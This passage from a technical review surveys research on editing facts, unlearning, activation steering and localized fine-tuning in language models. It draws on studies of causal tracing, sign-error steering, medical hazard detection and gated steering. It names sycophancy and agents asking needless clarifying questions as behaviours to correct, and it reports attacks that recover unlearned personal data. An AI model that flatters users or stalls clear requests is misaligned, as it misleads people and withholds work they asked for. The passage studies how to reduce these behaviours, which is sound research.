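### Why an edit can work away from the trace

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, and that some happen to do so. A strong edit at one layer may then override what five or ten others contribute. This idea extends Meng and colleagues' conjecture beyond the middle layers. If it is right, a trace can show which layers a model uses for a fact without showing which ones an editor has to change.

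It remains a hypothesis. Meng and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Zhao and colleagues as evidence that reordering a network's layers changes little, which supports treating layers as interchangeable. But Hase and colleagues cite the same study to show that arbitrary swaps do great damage, which would make their own hypothesis surprising.

The experiments also have a narrow scope. GPT-J and GPT-2 XL are old and small by current standards, and the prompts were short statements with short answers. The methods worked on whole layers, so the experiments couldn't test whether a finer location, such as a group of neurons, would have been a better guide to where to edit.

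### What tracing got right

Tracing did help to choose the token position. Hase and colleagues credit it with revealing that the last token of the subject's name is important, and ROME works better on average at that token than at others.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found the same pattern in masked diffusion models, which start with a blank answer, fill it in over several passes, and can read the text in both directions. In the two models Park and Jo studied most closely, tracing again pointed to early-to-middle MLPs at the last subject token. Edits worked best at that token and much worse at positions after the subject. The best layers for editing only partly overlapped with the traced ones, so Park and Jo chose layers by trying edits and measuring the results.

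They also found a failure that a better location could not have prevented. Suppose an edit changes Lionel Messi's team to "Inter Miami", with one token for each word. MEMIT calculated the new value with both tokens blank. But the model may fill in one token first and then have to predict the other from a half-finished answer, which the calculation did not cover. Edits with one-token answers worked, but edits failed more often as the answers got longer. Including half-finished answers in the calculation restored much of the lost performance without moving the edit.

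CounterFact, the standard dataset, had hidden the problem because 20,442 of its 20,877 new answers were a single token for one of these models.

### How newer editors choose their layers

If the choice of layer matters but tracing each fact doesn't help make it, one well-chosen layer might work for every fact. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) tested this in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* by editing each fact at every layer of three models, using a variant of ROME. In most cases, the best single layer for a whole dataset worked nearly as well as the best layer for each fact, and changed over 95 percent of answers as intended. The gap was larger on a dataset of biographies, but the single layer still did much better than the layer that tracing selected.

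| How the layer was chosen | Success in GPT-2 XL | Success in Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer for each fact | 89.0% | 93.0% |
| One best layer for all facts | 82.6% | 85.4% |
| Causal tracing | 68.9% | 68.2% |

The first two rows have an advantage because the researchers chose those layers using results on the same facts. But layers chosen on separate facts also did well on new ones. Trying every layer takes a lot of computation, so Datta and colleagues estimate the best one from gradients, which measure how a small change in each layer's weights would affect the old and new answers. Their method needs a sample of facts but no trial edits.

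Some other recent editors still rely on tracing. *Moir* (2026) edits the run of neighbouring layers with the largest total tracing effect. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traces general rules instead of single facts. Formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule had their strongest effects in earlier layers, while instances of the rule had theirs in middle layers. The method uses these differences to choose which groups of layers to edit. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) selects a layer without tracing. It picks the one that responds most strongly to the input, relative to the size of its weights, and edits that layer and its two neighbours.

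*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares three ways of choosing which layers to edit in a version of Gemma3 that handles images and text. Editing the last three layers succeeded 94.8 percent of the time, editing the layers identified by tracing 95.2 percent, and choosing layers separately for each input 96.0 percent. On a more detailed test of whether edits generalised, the scores were 70.9, 75.0 and 76.3, in the same order. Tracing may have helped on that test only because it avoided the last layers. The comparison cannot rule this out because it did not include an arbitrary set of middle layers.

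### Repairing code models neuron by neuron

*Neuron Patching* (Gu, Aleti and colleagues, 2023) applies the program-repair approach to single neurons in models that write code, using a method called MINT (also MENT). In one example, a model calls `distance.manhattan()`, which doesn't exist in the SciPy library, instead of `cityblock()`. MINT has to correct this without affecting the model's correct call to a related function, `chebyshev()`.

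MINT first ranks neurons by how much they contribute to the wrong token, using gradients. It then calculates a patch for each suspect neuron's write vector r:

new r = (r + αd) / (1 + α)

Here d is a rescaled direction from the wrong token toward the right one, and α sets how strongly the patch shifts the write vector in that direction. In program repair terms, the ranking is fault localization and the formula is patch generation.

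Unlike ordinary program repair, MINT simulates the patch on each suspect neuron, measures how far the right token rises, and ranks the neurons again by that gain. Gu and colleagues added this step because an attribution score measures how much a neuron contributed to the error, not how much patching it would help. Neurons may also compensate for one another, so the order of the patches can matter. *Mind the Gaps* later found little overlap between neurons that contributed to a failure and neurons suitable for patching, which supports ranking them again.

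MINT uses localization to narrow the search for neurons to change, then simulates edits to choose among them. It patches one neuron at a time until the right token ranks first, and undoes the changes if it reaches a set limit. It often needed only one or two neurons, and it outperformed earlier editing methods on three coding tasks. But it accepts the first patch that produces the required token, much as kPAR accepted the first patch that passed the tests.

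### Finding the step that looks up a fact

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed et al., 2024) provides the strongest evidence that a better location can improve an edit. Guo and colleagues distinguish two stages in recalling a fact. In the lookup stage, MLPs add information about a subject, such as the sport an athlete plays, to the residual stream. In the extraction stage, later components pick out that information and turn it into an answer. Guo and colleagues argue that causal tracing tends to select extraction components because it measures effects on the final answer. Editing those components could block one route to the answer while leaving the fact available through others.

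To find the lookup stage for athletes, the researchers trained probes at each layer to predict an athlete's sport, and chose the MLPs where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. They then fine-tuned only those MLPs to give 16 or 64 athletes a different sport. The training loss also included terms for keeping other facts and predicting ordinary text. They compared this with fine-tuning the same number of weights in components chosen by tracing or at random, and with fine-tuning the whole model. The experiments used Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

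The lookup edits did best when the test questions took a different form from the training prompts. Training used prompts such as "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of", while the test was multiple choice. After the lookup edits, the model gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than after any other type of edit.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether the old facts would come back. They retrained each edited model on the original sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63 percent of the forgotten facts after edits to traced components, but only about 20 percent after lookup edits. Probes could also still decode the old sport almost perfectly from the early layers after edits to traced components.

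The advantage was smaller when the task was to change every athlete in one sport to golf. On CounterFact, lookup edits again did better on multiple-choice questions, but retraining recovered almost nothing whichever components the researchers had edited, so they couldn't use retraining to compare the methods. They also had to find the lookup stage by manual analysis, with a different procedure for each dataset.

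Guo and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues about causal tracing, since their edits to traced components often did no better than updating the whole model. The two studies differ in what they located and how they judged success. Hase and colleagues tested whether a fact's tracing score predicted the best layer for editing it, mainly by checking whether the model gave the new answer to the edited prompt. ROME edits pass that check at almost every layer. Guo and colleagues located a stage of the computation and used harder tests, on which the choice of location could make more difference.

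### Forgetting facts whose location is known

Unlearning means removing information from a trained model. It is a useful test of localization because researchers can train facts into chosen weights and so know in advance where those facts are stored.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tried to make two models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, forget facts about invented authors. They first tested three existing methods for choosing which write vectors to change. Choosing the same number of vectors at random gave a better balance between forgetting the target facts and keeping the rest than these methods did.

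The localization methods might have picked the wrong places, so Lee and colleagues next stored facts in a known location. They trained each model on the facts to keep, updating all its weights. They then trained it on the facts to forget, but changed only a random 10 percent of the write vectors. They tried to remove those facts by changing either the same vectors or an equally large random set elsewhere.

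Unlearning in the true location rather than a random one made no reliable difference with any of four unlearning methods. With one method on Llama, the combined score for forgetting and retention, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.619 in the true location and 0.625 in the random one. Lee and colleagues also trained the chosen weights to reproduce the MLP outputs of a model that had never learned the facts. This worked about as well in the random location as in the true one.

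*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about known locations. The researchers trained personal details of invented people into models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They split the people into six groups and trained each group's details into its own random 5 percent of the weights open to this training. The models were meant to forget three of the groups and retain the other three.

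Researchers scored unlearning methods on how well their changes targeted the weights that held the information to be forgotten, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, suppressed the addresses well but scored only 0.515, barely above chance. A simple method restricted to the weights that held the addresses scored 0.915. It suppressed them about as well and did less damage to the model's general abilities.

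Boglioni and colleagues then trained the models on details of other people and asked for the forgotten details up to 200 times. The method that used the true location leaked the fewest email addresses, but SimNPO resisted the attack equally well for phone and driver's licence numbers. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025), the usual unlearning methods barely changed the parameter vectors that encoded concepts learned in ordinary training. Directly ablating those vectors removed the knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to attempts to extract it.

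| Study | Source of the location | Comparison | Main tests | Did the location help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | Causal tracing of each fact | Other layers | New answer on the edited prompt | Hardly |
| Guo and colleagues | Analysis of the lookup stage | Traced parts, random parts, whole model | New question format, retraining | Yes |
| Lee and colleagues | Known from training | Random location of equal size | Forgetting and retention | No |
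| Boglioni and colleagues | Known from training | Other unlearning methods | Forgetting, retention, later recovery | Yes |

The results for known locations conflict less than they seem to. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the facts to keep could be anywhere in the model, including the weights that held the facts to forget. Boglioni and colleagues stored the details to forget in separate weights from other people's details, so changes confined to the true location didn't alter the weights holding those other details. Their experiment is a favourable case for localization, because ordinary training doesn't separate facts so neatly.

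Boglioni and colleagues also lacked the control that Lee and colleagues used. They mainly compared the method they used with others that differed in both which weights they changed and how they changed them. The resistance to later recovery may come from targeting the right weights, or from confining the method to a small part of the model. Applying the same method to a random set of weights of equal size, then trying to recover the details in the same way, would separate the two explanations.

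## Steering a located direction: what moves and what breaks

Steering is easier to adjust and undo than the weight edits used to change facts, so it is a convenient way to test whether a direction found inside a model can correct the model's mistakes.

### The steering operation

Most steering starts from pairs of examples that differ in one behaviour. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, each pair is a question with a flattering answer and a frank one. The researcher records the residual stream at a chosen layer for both answers (h⁺ and h⁻), subtracts one from the other, and averages the differences over all N pairs:

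v = (1/N) × Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

Steering then adds a multiple of this direction to the stream x at the same layer:

x′ = x + αv

Suppose the stream has only two numbers, and two pairs give the differences (2, 0) and (3, 2). Their average is v = (2.5, 1). With α = 2, adding αv changes a stream of (4, 4) to (9, 6). A negative α pushes the stream away from the behaviour.

The multiplier α is the dose, but the same α can be a nudge in one model and a violent shove in another. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore also measures the dose relative to the stream:

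relative dose = |α| × (length of v) / (typical length of x)

If v is 4 units long, setting α = 1.5 adds a vector 6 units long. That is a tenth of the stream's length if the stream is 60 units long, but half if it is 12.

Removing a direction takes a different formula, in which d is the direction scaled to length 1:

x′ = x − α(x · d)d

The product x · d measures how much of the direction the stream contains. If it is 2, removing the direction with α = 1 leaves 0, and α = 3 leaves −4. Adding a direction shifts the stream by the same amount on every input, while removing it has a larger effect on inputs where more of it was present.

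### One intervention on five models

Agarwal and colleagues used removal to correct wrong signs like the minus in Qwen's determinant. They studied five open models on 4×4 determinants and on integration by parts, a calculus method whose formula puts a minus sign before a new integral. They collected 1,528 solutions with a sign error and 1,725 correct ones. They used 1,000 of these solutions to choose layers and set pass marks, and kept the other 2,253 for testing.

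They computed the direction from each model's output matrix, which has a row for each token, so they didn't need contrasting examples. They subtracted the row for "+" from the row for "−", adjusted the result for the model's final rescaling step, and set its length to 1. Moving the stream along this direction raises the score of "−" relative to "+". They then removed the direction from the outputs of two late layers in each model, at the position just before the sign, while replaying the model's own solution.

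The table shows how often the wrong sign's lead peaked in the last quarter of the network and how often removal at α = 3 turned a minus into a plus in held-out solutions with a sign error.

| Model | Determinant errors that peaked late | Minus signs flipped, determinants | Minus signs flipped, integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 17 of 41 (41%) | 15 of 28 (54%) |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
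| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 42 of 121 (35%) | 13 of 14 (93%) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | 39 of 114 (34%) | 39 of 56 (70%) |
| Phi-4-14B | 97% | 5 of 122 (4%) | 3 of 68 (4%) |

On integration by parts, 70 to 100 percent of errors peaked late, depending on the model, and Phi-4 again had the highest share. Phi-4 therefore had the most consistent error location on both tasks, yet it was also the hardest to steer on both. A random direction of the same size flipped only one of 923 minus signs across all the models, so the flips came from the sign direction and not from general disturbance.

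The shares of errors that peaked late cover only errors in which the wrong sign led by at least 2 logits at the end of the network. Among all held-out determinant errors, 95 percent peaked late in Phi, but only 61 percent did in Qwen and 52 percent in Mistral. The steering test also left out errors that peaked in the first few layers, which removed 48 of Qwen's 73 held-out determinant errors with a minus. The 93 percent for Llama rests on 14 cases, and nine of Llama's 42 flips on determinants reversed a sign that was already correct.

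The location was also where models write signs generally, not specifically where they go wrong. Correct signs settled just as late as incorrect ones, except in Gemma's determinants, and four of the five models settled late even on plain subtraction.

Agarwal and colleagues preregistered the study, fixing their predictions and pass marks before scoring each model's held-out cases. Of 29 scored predictions, 23 passed, including the prediction that Phi would hardly move. Four of the six failures were near misses for Gemma, where the layers fixed in advance turned out not to be the best ones. They added the steering test on Llama's determinants after the original plan, so they labelled it exploratory. They had set Phi's pass marks using its earlier cases, so the successful prediction shows that Phi's resistance was repeatable, not that anyone could have foreseen it from the location alone.

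### Why Phi-4 resists

Steering had to overcome much larger leads for the wrong sign in Phi. In the cases used for planning, Phi's median lead on determinants was 17.8 logits, compared with roughly 5.5 to 7.5 for Gemma, Llama and Qwen and less for Mistral. Steering at α = 3 cut Phi's lead to a little over half its original size, so a lead of 17.8 fell to about 10 and the minus sign still had the higher logit. Steering flipped only two of Phi's errors in the planning cases, the two with the smallest leads, 3.5 and 3.75.

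Fifteen late MLP layers pushed toward the written sign, and the two that the researchers steered supplied only 19 percent of the MLPs' total push on determinants. Replacing the outputs of all fifteen with their averages lowered the lead by just 1.34 logits.

Much stronger steering did affect Phi. At α = 12, steering one layer flipped 12 of 57 determinant errors, and steering another flipped 29 of 40 integration errors. But the average push on the integration errors, 31.3 logits, was larger than the minus sign's lead in any of them, so it would have overwhelmed almost any preference for a minus. The researchers also calculated a separate steering strength for each error from that error's own response, which is possible only for errors already noticed. Even then, they flipped only five of ten determinant errors and two of six integration errors.

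### Stamps, amplifiers and correct minus signs

Some late layers acted as stamps, which push toward "−" regardless of which sign the model is writing, and others acted as amplifiers, which push toward whichever sign the model is already about to write. Agarwal and colleagues distinguished the two using solutions where the model wrote a plus. When those solutions were wrong, Qwen's layer 75 pushed against the plus by 0.72 logits, as a stamp would, and Llama's layer 79 pushed toward it by 2.99 logits, as an amplifier would. Qwen still writes many correct plus signs because layer 77 counteracts the stamps.

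No model had a plus stamp among the layers singled out. A suggested explanation is that written mathematics marks negative numbers with a sign and usually leaves positive ones unmarked. One of Qwen's minus stamps was already present before its chat training.

They also steered solutions where the sign was correct, to find out what the direction represented. Steering along a direction that represented "wrong" would not change these solutions. The table gives the results for determinants at α = 3, combining the planning and held-out cases.

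| Model | Minus flipped in wrong solutions | Plus flipped in wrong solutions | Correct minus broken | Correct plus broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 33 of 84 | 2 of 131 | 74 of 126 | 6 of 62 |
| Qwen | 11 of 39 | 0 of 104 | 66 of 159 | 0 of 29 |
| Llama | 42 of 121 | 29 of 68 | 131 of 138 | 0 of 72 |
| Mistral | 62 of 185 | 21 of 38 | 92 of 147 | 42 of 53 |
| Phi | 6 of 173 | 1 of 30 | 2 of 176 | 1 of 23 |

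In Llama, removing the direction broke 95 percent of the correct minus signs and flipped 35 percent of the minus signs in wrong solutions, while every correct plus sign survived. The direction therefore represents the minus sign rather than the error. In Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, correct minus signs also broke at a higher rate than those in wrong solutions flipped. Because a model that is usually right has far more correct signs that removal could break, a later section gives the net benefit at realistic error rates.

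Qwen's results on integration by parts were better. Removing the direction flipped 13 of 35 minus signs in wrong solutions, all to the right sign, and broke none of the 50 correct ones. The numbers are small, but they show that removing a direction with no information about correctness can still be a useful repair if correct answers are harder to flip than wrong ones.

The difference between stamps and amplifiers explains only part of the pattern. Removing a stamp shouldn't weaken a plus, and in Qwen and Gemma it hardly ever did. Removing an amplifier's push should weaken a plus as well. That fits the 29 that flipped in Llama's wrong solutions, but not the 72 correct ones that did not flip. Agarwal and colleagues also propose that stamps are easier to steer than amplifiers. Their results contradict this, because Llama, the clearest amplifier, flipped more often than Qwen, the clearest stamp,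 on both tasks. The size of the lead and the number of layers behind it better explain why Phi is hard to steer.

They also tried replacing a layer's activation in wrong solutions with the average from correct ones. In Llama this appeared to repair 27 of 189 errors. But the correct solutions contained a different mix of plus and minus signs, and when they matched the solutions by sign, the number fell to 8.

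In all these tests, the researchers had help that they wouldn't have in a real repair. They knew which sign was wrong, steered only there, and scored only that sign. When they steered at high doses and let models write whole solutions, many of the solutions had no readable final answer, so the researchers couldn't measure how often a flipped sign led to a correct determinant.

### Missed emergencies in patient messages

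In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested steering on a task with more serious consequences. They gave two models 400 short medical cases and asked whether each contained a hazard that needed action, such as a dangerous drug interaction. Physicians had judged 144 hazardous and 256 harmless.

Qwen 2.5 7B flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards, a sensitivity of 45 percent. Yet a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2 percent. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random hazardous case above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 50 percent. Basu and colleagues describe the 53-percentage-point difference as a gap between what the model knows and what it does.

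That subtraction mixes two different measures. Comparing accuracy is fairer, and on that measure the probe classified 96 percent of the cases correctly, while the model's answers were right on 281 of 400, or 70 percent. The way the cases were collected may also explain some of the probe's accuracy. One physician wrote half of them, including 132 of the hazards, and the other half were real patient messages, of which 188 were harmless. A classifier that labelled every physician-written case a hazard and every patient message harmless would be right on 320 of the 400 cases.

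The researchers then tried four ways of using the internal signal to improve answers. One used Steerling-8B, a model built to route its calculations through thousands of named medical concepts that a user can turn up or down. The other three used Qwen. The table gives the dose with the best balance for each method.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Changing named concepts (Steerling) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
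| Raising sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching at layer 22, α = 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Adding a "truthfulness" direction at layer 23, α = 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The Steerling result came from switching off the hazard concepts, which should have made the model miss more hazards. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 missed hazards and lost 29 that the model had caught, so the chosen concepts probably had nothing to do with the changes.

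The last two rows describe nearly the same method. In both, the researchers averaged the activations for hazards Qwen had detected, subtracted the average for those it had missed, and added the resulting direction at one layer. At α = 1, each method gained as many detections as it lost. At α = 10, the direction at layer 23 produced a net gain of 15, which would raise sensitivity from 45 to 56 percent. A random direction did just as well at α = 1 but made things worse at α = 5, which suggests the chosen direction mattered at larger α. The researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at α = 10.

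Even the best result is uncertain. Basu and colleagues tested the direction on the same 144 hazards they used to build it. They also didn't report how many harmless cases the steered model flagged. A direction that made Qwen recommend a doctor for every message would correct every miss and still catch every hazard the model had caught before, but it would be useless for triage.

The scoring was also flawed. A program counted an answer as a warning only if it contained a phrase such as "call your doctor", so it missed equivalent advice such as contacting "the patient's healthcare provider". A better list of phrases raised Qwen's original sensitivity to 73 percent, leaving 39 misses instead of 79. By that count, at least 40 of the hazards that steering was supposed to correct had already received a warning. Some of the 19 corrections may therefore have changed only the wording.

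The failure of the autoencoder features is weak evidence against autoencoders in general. The researchers trained their autoencoder on only 62,662 tokens from the 400 cases. About 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active on each token, far too many for each to represent a single concept, and 3,695 were statistically associated with hazards. The researchers attribute the lack of any effect to compensation by later layers, but poor features or too weak a change would have produced the same result. Both models were also small by current standards, with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

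### Prompting and fine-tuning usually steer better

Asking a model to behave differently is much simpler than changing its activations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these two methods and fine-tuning on two Gemma-2 models, using sets of 500 concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Each method had to make the model work a concept into its answers to ordinary instructions.

A language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

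score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the score zero. A method therefore can't score well by filling the answer with mentions of bridges and ignoring the question. Wu and colleagues also used AUROC to measure how well most of the methods could detect the concept in a text.

| Method | Detection | Steering score |
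|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| Direction trained both to detect and to steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, since a model may not use the information a probe can read. Choosing autoencoder features for their detection ability raised their detection score to 0.917 but slightly lowered their steering score, to 0.157. The direction trained for both detection and steering came much closer to fine-tuning, so the weakness comes more from using a direction found only by reading activations than from steering with a single direction.

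Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark was unfair to autoencoders because it relied on poor labels for their features. They matched features to tags, such as "baseball", that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, kept the best matches, and chose a steering strength for each feature separately. On several forums, the selected features steered the larger Gemma model about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, though prompting still did better. The comparison with LoRA is only approximate, because the LoRA scores came from other concepts and simpler labels also improved prompting.

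Mentioning a bridge is also easy to request in a prompt, but a model that can't apply the sign rule reliably may not improve when told to be careful with signs. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about controlling a model's topic or style than about correcting its errors.

### Where steering works well

Steering is most reliable when the examples used to build the direction agree with one another. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues built directions for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B and tested them on multiple-choice questions (*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 2025). On average, steering made the desired answer more likely, but on about a third of the questions it made that answer less likely. This share ranged from 3 to 50 percent across behaviours.

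Averaging can hide this kind of disagreement. If two pairs of examples give the differences (1, 2) and (1, −2), their average is (1, 0), which points in the direction of neither. Braun and colleagues measured agreement by the cosine similarity between each difference and the average, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0.45 in this example. Steering had larger effects and fewer reversals for behaviours with higher similarity. It also worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer formed separate clusters along the direction. Both checks need only the training examples, so a researcher can run them before steering.

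Rewording the prompts used to build the directions didn't help much. Seven kinds of prompt gave quite different directions for the same behaviour, with similarities as low as 0.07, but these directions worked about equally well on average. Braun (2025) concludes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that a single direction is often too simple to represent the behaviour.

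For behaviours that have a usable direction, the effects of steering carry over well to new questions. Raj steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, choosing each layer and steering strength on one set of questions and then testing them on another. The chosen settings changed the probability of the target answer by an average of 12.5 percentage points on the first set and 12.4 on the second. Random directions and directions built from shuffled labels had almost no effect.

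Keeping the models' other abilities intact was harder. Raj allowed only steering strengths that appeared to lower scores on three tests of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than a fixed number of points, then checked both the behaviour and the abilities on new questions.

| Largest loss allowed | Settings with a usable dose | Settings that passed both checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 |
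| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 |

Each setting is one behaviour in one model, steered up or down. With about 1,500 questions per test, a 1-point drop is hard to rule out, so the poor result at 1 point may partly reflect noise.

Damage also appeared outside the three protected tests. At the 3-point limit, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell by 10.2 points on average, though the set had only 64 problems and the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 settings. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) warns that a model can keep its general abilities after steering and still become less safe. Some of that harm may be avoidable. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), adding a constraint to protect safety reduced the intended effect on multiple-choice questions by at most about one percentage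 point.

Steering that works on multiple-choice questions may not have the same effect when a model writes freely. In Raj's tests, steering changed sycophancy as intended. Its average rating on a scale from 0 to 4 was 1.35 when Raj steered against it, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when Raj steered toward it. But hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether Raj steered toward it or against it. In a few cases, steering also made Llama 3.1 keep writing without ever finishing its answer.

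Sycophancy also suits steering because a developer may want less of it in every answer. A wrong minus sign needs correcting only where it occurs, and a fixed direction doesn't identify those places. Steering can repair such errors only if a separate mechanism determines when to apply it, as in the gated steering of agents that ask needless questions. The next section compares that method with fine-tuning.

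## Fine-tuning only the located part, or the whole model

Unlike steering, fine-tuning puts a correction into the weights. A developer can use a location to guide fine-tuning by training only the located layers, removing located directions from the activations during training, or using located features to choose the training data.

### LoRA and the choice of layers

Training every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, and each corrected copy is as big as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing each weight matrix W₀ and training two thin matrices, A and B, beside it. For an input x, the output becomes

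h = W₀x + (α/r) × BAx

A reduces x to r numbers, and B expands them back to the full length. The rank r is small, often below ten, and α is a constant that sets the scale of the change. B starts at zero, so the model behaves as before until training begins. GPT-3's activations have 12,288 numbers, and a square matrix of that size holds about 151 million weights. With r = 4, A and B together hold 98,304 weights. After training, a developer can add the change to W₀ so that the model runs no slower, and can subtract it later to undo the repair.

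Restricting LoRA to a band of layers means adding the trainable low-rank matrices A and B only to those layers. Earlier layers process a prompt exactly as they did before fine-tuning, while later layers keep their old weights but receive a changed residual stream. The band therefore has to build the whole correction from the information in the stream at that depth. Training fewer weights reduces the model's capacity to change in unwanted ways, but also its capacity to learn when the correction should apply.

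### Image classifiers damaged in a known place

Experiments on image classifiers gave good reason to train only part of a network. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) took a network trained to sort small photographs into ten classes and added noise to the weights of one part. They then compared retraining each part alone with retraining the whole network. The table gives the resulting accuracy in percent.

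| Part retrained | Noise in first block | Noise in second block | Noise in third block | Noise in last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 92.5 | 27.7 | 27.2 | 37.4 |
| Second block | 68.8 | 92.6 | 46.6 | 61.0 |
| Third block | 48.0 | 59.7 | 92.1 | 92.0 |
| Last layer | 33.7 | 34.8 | 62.0 | 91.8 |
| Everything | 87.8 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 91.3 |

Retraining the damaged part always worked. Retraining a different part usually failed, although retraining the third block could compensate for damage in the last layer. Retraining the whole model worked nearly as well as retraining the damaged part unless the damage was in the first block, so knowing the location was mainly useful for avoiding the wrong block.

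Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern when they changed the images or labels instead of the weights. Training the first block worked best for corrupted photographs, and training the last layer worked best for changed labels. If a camera swaps two colour channels, for example, the first layer can swap them back, so the later layers don't need to change. Training the whole network on a small dataset may alter parts that were already right. The advantage of training only the first block over training the whole network shrank with more data.

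The most reliable way to choose which block to fine-tune was to train each one separately and compare the results on held-out data. When the labels had changed, fine-tuning the block chosen this way gave 93.8 percent accuracy, compared with 85.9 percent for fine-tuning the whole model. An automatic method that trained layers faster if their gradients were large relative to their weights gave 87.7 percent.

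### Finding the decision to ask

Zavattari and colleagues compared restricted and full training as ways to correct the needless questions that language-model agents asked in the simulated workspace described earlier. Each request came in two versions that differed only in the three items in the workspace, which made the same wording clear in one version and ambiguous in the other. A rule with access to the right answer stood in for a human supervisor and supplied a correction whenever the model asked a needless question.

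The method needs models that sometimes ask and sometimes act on clear requests. Only five of 13 model families qualified. The others always asked, never asked, or couldn't follow the reply format.

The researchers trained a probe at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the model would ask. They took the probe's direction d, scaled to length 1, and set the amount of it in the residual stream to a target t:

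x′ = x + (t − x · d)d

The researchers tried two targets for the stream's value along d. If the stream averages 6 when the model asks a question and 2 when it acts, the milder target is 2, and the stronger target is −2, which is as far below 2 as 2 is below 6. The table shows how often each target turned a needless question into an action, in cases they had not used to choose the layer or target.

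| Model | Depth of the chosen layer | Flipped, milder target | Flipped, stronger target | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78% | 20% | 97% | 74 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 81% | 12% | 83% | 76 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 66% | 20% | 72% | 79 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 55% | 16% | 95% | 81 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 55% | 75% | 100% | 24 |

The models also usually took the right action. When Qwen wrote full replies under the stronger intervention, it acted on the correct object in 95 percent of cases.

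Random directions flipped nothing at these layers, but this control is weaker than it seems because the researchers tested them only with the milder target. Asking and acting cases have almost the same average along a random direction, so the intervention barely moved the stream. The control shows that the procedure alone doesn't cause flips, but an equally strong push in another direction might also cause them.

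A more demanding control used a "style" direction, the difference between the model's activations when told always to ask and when told never to ask. With the milder target on Qwen, the probe's direction flipped 15 of 74 cases and the style direction flipped five. On Gemma, the probe's direction flipped nine of 76 and the style direction flipped all 76. The probe's direction affected Gemma's decision, but it was not the most effective one.

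In the four models that asked most often, a second probe's reading was that the request was clear, even when the model asked a clarifying question. The evidence that the decision to ask does not depend on this reading comes mainly from Qwen and Gemma, and only 25 cases tested whether changing the reading could make a model ask when it otherwise would not. Phi-4 asked on only about 36 percent of clear requests, and in those cases its reading was much closer to "ambiguous". Training a model to recognise ambiguity better might therefore help Phi-4, but in the other four, this recognition already worked.

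### Steering only when two probes disagree

Zavattari and colleagues used the two probes together to decide when to steer, changing the activation only if one classified the request as clear and the other predicted a question. This leaves most legitimate questions unaffected.

In three runs of 200 new requests on Qwen, total failures fell from 91 to 24, from 86 to 17 and from 95 to 16, a drop of 74 to 83 percent. The model asked only two to four fewer legitimate questions per run, out of about 93. But the number of ambiguous requests it acted on without asking rose from 8 to 11, from 6 to 8 and from 5 to 9. These errors can do more harm than a needless question, because the agent may deliver the wrong document.

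In all three runs, telling Qwen in the prompt not to ask unnecessary questions increased the number of times the simulated supervisor had to intervene, although in one run the number rose only from 65 to 66.

On Gemma, gated steering reduced the supervisor's workload by 89 percent with the style direction, compared with 63 percent with the probe's direction. The gate provided the selectivity in both cases, so a good gate may matter more than finding the exact direction that carries the decision.

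Finer units didn't separate asking from style on Gemma. Ten features from a sparse autoencoder predicted the decision almost as well as the probe, but setting them to the milder target flipped the decision in only seven of 78 cases. Changing the features associated with asking but not with style flipped none.

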